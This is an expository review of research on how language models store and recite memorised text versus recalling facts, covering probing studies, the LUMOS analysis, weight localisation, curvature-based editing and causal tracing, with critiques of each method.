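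A probe, which is a classifier trained on a model's activations, may find information that the model doesn't use. It may also rely on something other than what the researchers meant it to detect. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) trained a probe on the activations of a small Qwen model to tell 200 maths problems from 200 factual questions of similar length. The probe was right 99.75% of the time, but a classifier that used only the words of the questions was right 96% of the time, so the probe may have detected little more than the vocabulary of maths problems. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) also separates reasoning questions from memory questions by their activations. Sorting questions by type doesn't show whether a model recited its answer to a factual question.

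Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether a text was in its training data. They compared these probes with a classifier that saw only the text, and with probes trained on shuffled labels. They scored the results as in the Hubble comparisons, so 0.5 means no information. On Wikipedia texts from before and after a model's cutoff, the best probe scored 0.78, well above the text-only classifier. On two sets of post-training examples for the Tulu 3 model, where no date separated the groups, the best scores were only 0.55 and 0.61. The Wikipedia probe may therefore have partly detected whether the model was familiar with the events described.

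Dai and colleagues also measured how much of the information in the activations the model uses. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the next token and compared its predictions with those of the model's output layer applied to the same activations. After ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems, both the probe and the output layer got better at predicting the training problems relative to other problems. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reconstructing texts, the relative improvement was mainly in the output layer's predictions. Training can therefore change how much a model's predictions reveal about a text without adding much to what a probe can find.

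### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

The same distinction applies to facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured knowledge of a fact as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

Suppose the question is who wrote *Disgrace*, and the candidates are J. M. Coetzee and four other novelists. If Coetzee scores higher than three of the four, K is 0.75. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, so the two methods can be compared on the same pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

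Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe gave higher values of K than any measure based on the output probabilities, by 40% on average. The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

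Part of the difference may come from the probe's training. It learned from about 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author), so it may have picked up general signs of a right answer.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that such "hidden" facts may be ones a model can state when the prompt provides the right context. Their tests, which didn't use internal states, fit this explanation. The strongest models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall between the two was often more than 25 percentage points.

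### LUMOS

Neither of these studies checked whether the facts were in the training data. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, did so for the OLMo 2 Instruct models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They sorted the models' answers into four classes:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Robust memorization | Knowledge attrition |
| Not seen in training | Systematic generalization | Epistemic void |

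The names are stronger than the classes justify, since a lucky guess on a seen topic counts as robust memorisation. Ye and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently a model gave the same answer and how confident it seemed internally. For example, they interpret a wrong answer on a seen topic as "latent knowledge" if the internal measures are high.

The study measured exposure by counting the names of people, places and concepts in the pretraining corpus, using exact string matching. "Head" names were among the most frequent, while "tail" names occurred exactly once. A language model then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions from passages in the corpus. The unseen questions concerned events after 25 March 2025 and came from RealTime QA, a news quiz, and from Wikipedia articles on current events. Each model answered every question 11 times, ten of them with random sampling.

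On questions about rare names, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% correctly, while a linear probe of its internal states scored 84%. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 68% correctly, and the probe again scored 84%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models encode rare facts but have trouble retrieving them, and that larger models have less trouble.

But the two percentages measure different things. The probe's 84% is the average probability it gave to correct answers, so a probe that gave every answer a probability of 84%, right or wrong, would get the same score. The study also used a classifier called SAPLMA, which chooses one of the four options from the activations, as the model does in its answer. Its results allow a fairer comparison, and the full set of current-events questions provides a control:

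| Model | Tail names: classifier | Tail names: model's answers | Events after the cutoff: classifier | Events after the cutoff: model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 75.7% | 53.6% | 67.1% | 47.5% |
| 13B | 77.5% | 60.9% | 74.8% | 52.6% |
| 32B | 79.4% | 68.2% | 75.0% | 60.5% |

The classifier beat the models' answers by 11 to 22 points on rare facts and by 14 to 22 points on events after the cutoff. The models can't have stored most of those later facts, though Ye and colleagues note that some of the questions may be answerable from earlier knowledge. The classifier must therefore have used other clues, such as which option looked most plausible. Random sampling also lowered the models' scores but not the classifier's. For both reasons, the gap on rare facts is weak evidence that the models had stored facts they couldn't state.

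**Self-checking.** Ye and colleagues also asked the models whether their own answers were correct. With step-by-step reasoning, the largest model correctly judged about 83% of its answers on seen academic topics but only 49% on unseen ones, which is about chance for a yes-or-no judgement. Without that reasoning, the figure for unseen topics was 53% to 55%.

The main weakness of the study is how it chose its unseen questions. To remove questions that earlier knowledge might answer, the researchers asked all three models each question without the options, 11 times each. They dropped any question that any model had ever answered correctly. This selects questions that the models find hard, so it should lower accuracy on unseen material by construction. An appendix gives the results without the filter. For the largest model, without step-by-step reasoning, they are:

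| | Seen, academic | Seen, web | RealTime QA, filtered / all | Current events, filtered / all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 83.0% | 80.2% | 43.6% / 41.8% | 43.8% / 60.5% |
| Correct self-checks | 83.8% | 79.7% | 54.8% / 66.9% | 53.5% / 64.3% |
| Linear probe score | 71.3% | 78.3% | 50.6% / 51.2% | 51.1% / 83.0% |

Without the filter, accuracy on current events is 17 points higher, and self-checking is well above chance on both sets. With step-by-step reasoning, self-checking accuracy is 64% on both sets, rather than 49%. The filter didn't have the expected effect on RealTime QA. The smallest model scored lower on the full set of questions (25%) than on the filtered set (34%), so the two versions may differ in some other way.

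The high self-checking scores on seen topics may also not reflect an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The largest model got 83.0% of the academic questions right, so it could have scored 83.0% on self-checking by calling every answer correct. It actually scored 83.8%. On web topics, calling every answer correct would have given it a slightly higher score than it got. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for the balance between right and wrong answers.

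Name counts are also a rough measure of exposure. They leave out mentions under other names, and they don't show whether the corpus states a particular fact. Writing the questions from passages in the corpus makes it likely that each fact occurs at least once, but the counts don't measure how often it does.

Exposure made less difference for maths problems than for facts. The largest model solved, on average, 90% of the GSM8K problems from its training data and 88% of the test problems in a single attempt.

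### Where a model stores recited passages

Some researchers have looked for the weights behind recitation instead of training probes. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model trained on the Pile. Given the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 442. The researchers compared these with 12,422 paragraphs for which it got at most the first ten tokens right.

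The gradients of the memorised paragraphs were relatively stronger in the lower layers, nearest the input. One attention head in a low layer stood out, and it focused mainly on rare words. Attention heads let the model use information from earlier tokens. Changing a single distinctive word sometimes disrupted a recitation. In one paragraph, the word "email" appeared about 20 tokens before the model began writing, and replacing it with a random token cut the exact match by 45 tokens.

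To check that they had found the right weights, Stoehr and colleagues trained the model to forget the paragraphs by changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed more of the memorised text, and disturbed other text less, than changing all the weights, while changing a random 0.1% didn't work.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, found that the model components that start a recitation can also continue it, but some other components can only continue a recitation that has already started.

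Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, extended this work to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared memorised passages with others that occurred about as often but that the model couldn't reproduce. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two groups began to separate in the first 1% of training. The lower layers again contributed most, although the whole model was involved.

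Repetition seems to matter partly because training on other data undoes memorisation. That training tended to make passages with more than five copies less predictable to the model, so the model had to be trained on them again. It had much less effect on passages the model had memorised from five copies or fewer.

Eichin and colleagues stopped nearly all the recitation they tested by setting well under 0.1% of the weights to zero, with little effect on the control passages. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. But they tested only 32 passages of each type. They also asked no factual questions, so the same weights could be necessary for recalling facts too.

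### What else disappears with recitation

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested recall of facts and recitation together. They used curvature, which influence functions also use, to find weights that matter to only a few texts. A small change to certain combinations of weights makes a single memorised passage much less predictable, so the curvature for that passage is high in those directions. Different passages depend on different combinations, so curvature in these directions is low when averaged over many texts.

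Suppose there are 1,000 passages. One combination of weights has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and zero for the others, so its average is 0.1. Another has a curvature of 2 for every passage, so its average is 2. Removing combinations with low average curvature should therefore affect recitation more than general skills.

Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. In parts of three of its 32 layers, they kept the combinations with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and removed the rest. They then tested the edited model:

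| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, the model was therefore much better at recalling facts than at reciting passages. But the recitation tests require more correct tokens than the fact tests. A passage from the training data counted only if the model reproduced all 48 tokens, which it did in 3.4% of cases after the edit. This implies an average success rate of 93% per token when the earlier tokens were right (0.93⁴⁸ ≈ 0.03). For famous quotations, which required eight tokens, the rate was about 80% per token (0.80⁸ ≈ 0.17).

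At those rates, a one-token answer would survive 80% to 93% of the time and a two-token answer 64% to 87%. The figures for factual questions are in this range, so output length alone may explain much of the difference between recitation and recall.

At one layer, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the weight combinations 23% more strongly than ordinary text did. TriviaQA questions, which the model had to answer from memory, resembled memorised text in this respect. This suggests that recall and recitation depend on some of the same kinds of weights.

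The edited model also made mistakes in arithmetic, so low curvature isn't specific to memorised text. In one example, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised such sums, or that exact calculation may need weights with few other uses. Either way, the method finds narrowly used weights, whether or not they store memorised text.

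Results also varied widely between kinds of fact. Accuracy fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries. The largest drops were generally for facts that connect two things seldom mentioned together in the training data of an earlier OLMo model. The more common facts therefore behaved more like general skills and less like recited passages than the rare ones did.

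### Exact recall, heuristics and guesses

A model might also complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, collected completions of four types for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models:

- **Exact recall:** correct answers about well-known subjects, consistent across at least five wordings, with no obvious clue in the name or the prompt.
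- **Heuristics:** consistent answers about invented people, which must come from clues such as the sound of a name.
- **Guesswork:** answers of the right kind, such as a city, that change with the wording.
- **Generic text:** continuations of ordinary sentences that don't state a fact.

They analysed these with causal tracing, which tests where in the model the information about a subject matters. The researchers scramble the subject's name so that the answer becomes less likely, then restore the activations at one place and see how much of the probability returns:

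share recovered = (p restored − p scrambled) / (p original − p scrambled)

Suppose scrambling the name Coetzee lowers the probability of "Cape Town" from 0.6 to 0.1. If restoring one layer's activations then raises it to 0.4, this recovers 60% of the loss.

Only exact recall had a clear peak in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Earlier researchers had found the same peak and concluded that models look up facts there. But Saynova and colleagues got a similar peak from a mixture of examples in which the model used heuristics or guessed two-thirds of the time. Averaging over examples can therefore make a model appear to recall facts when it mostly doesn't.

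A small classifier trained on the tracing results chose the correct one of four types in 72% to 78% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. This is a promising way to detect guesses, but the heuristics examples all used invented names and the exact recall examples used well-known ones, so the classifier may partly detect whether the model recognises the name.

"Exact recall" also doesn't rule out recitation. Saynova and colleagues use the term to mean memory of a fact rather than of an exact string, but a model that has memorised many sentences about the subject could pass their test, as it could other rewording tests. They also used the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, rather than the training data, to estimate whether a model had stored a fact.

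### Whether there is a signature of recitation

No one has yet found an internal signature that separates reciting a passage from recalling a fact. The evidence that low layers matter for recitation comes from studies that included no factual questions, and the peak for exact recall comes from a study that included no recited passages. Merullo and colleagues compared recitation and recall directly, but found weights that both seem to need.

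A fair test would train one model on invented biographies, randomly assigning each one to be repeated word for word or reworded every time it appears. Researchers would then ask for the same kinds of detail about people from both groups and keep only the correct answers. If a probe could tell the groups apart for people it hadn't been trained on, it would be detecting a difference in how the model learned the facts, not in subject, familiarity or length. To show that the model used that difference, researchers would also have to remove it and check that the model could no longer recite the text but still answered reworded questions correctly.

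The probe might still work on only one model. Nabi found that further training with reinforcement learning changed the direction that separated maths problems from factual questions. The new direction's cosine similarity to the original averaged about 0.45, although a new probe could separate the two types as well as before.
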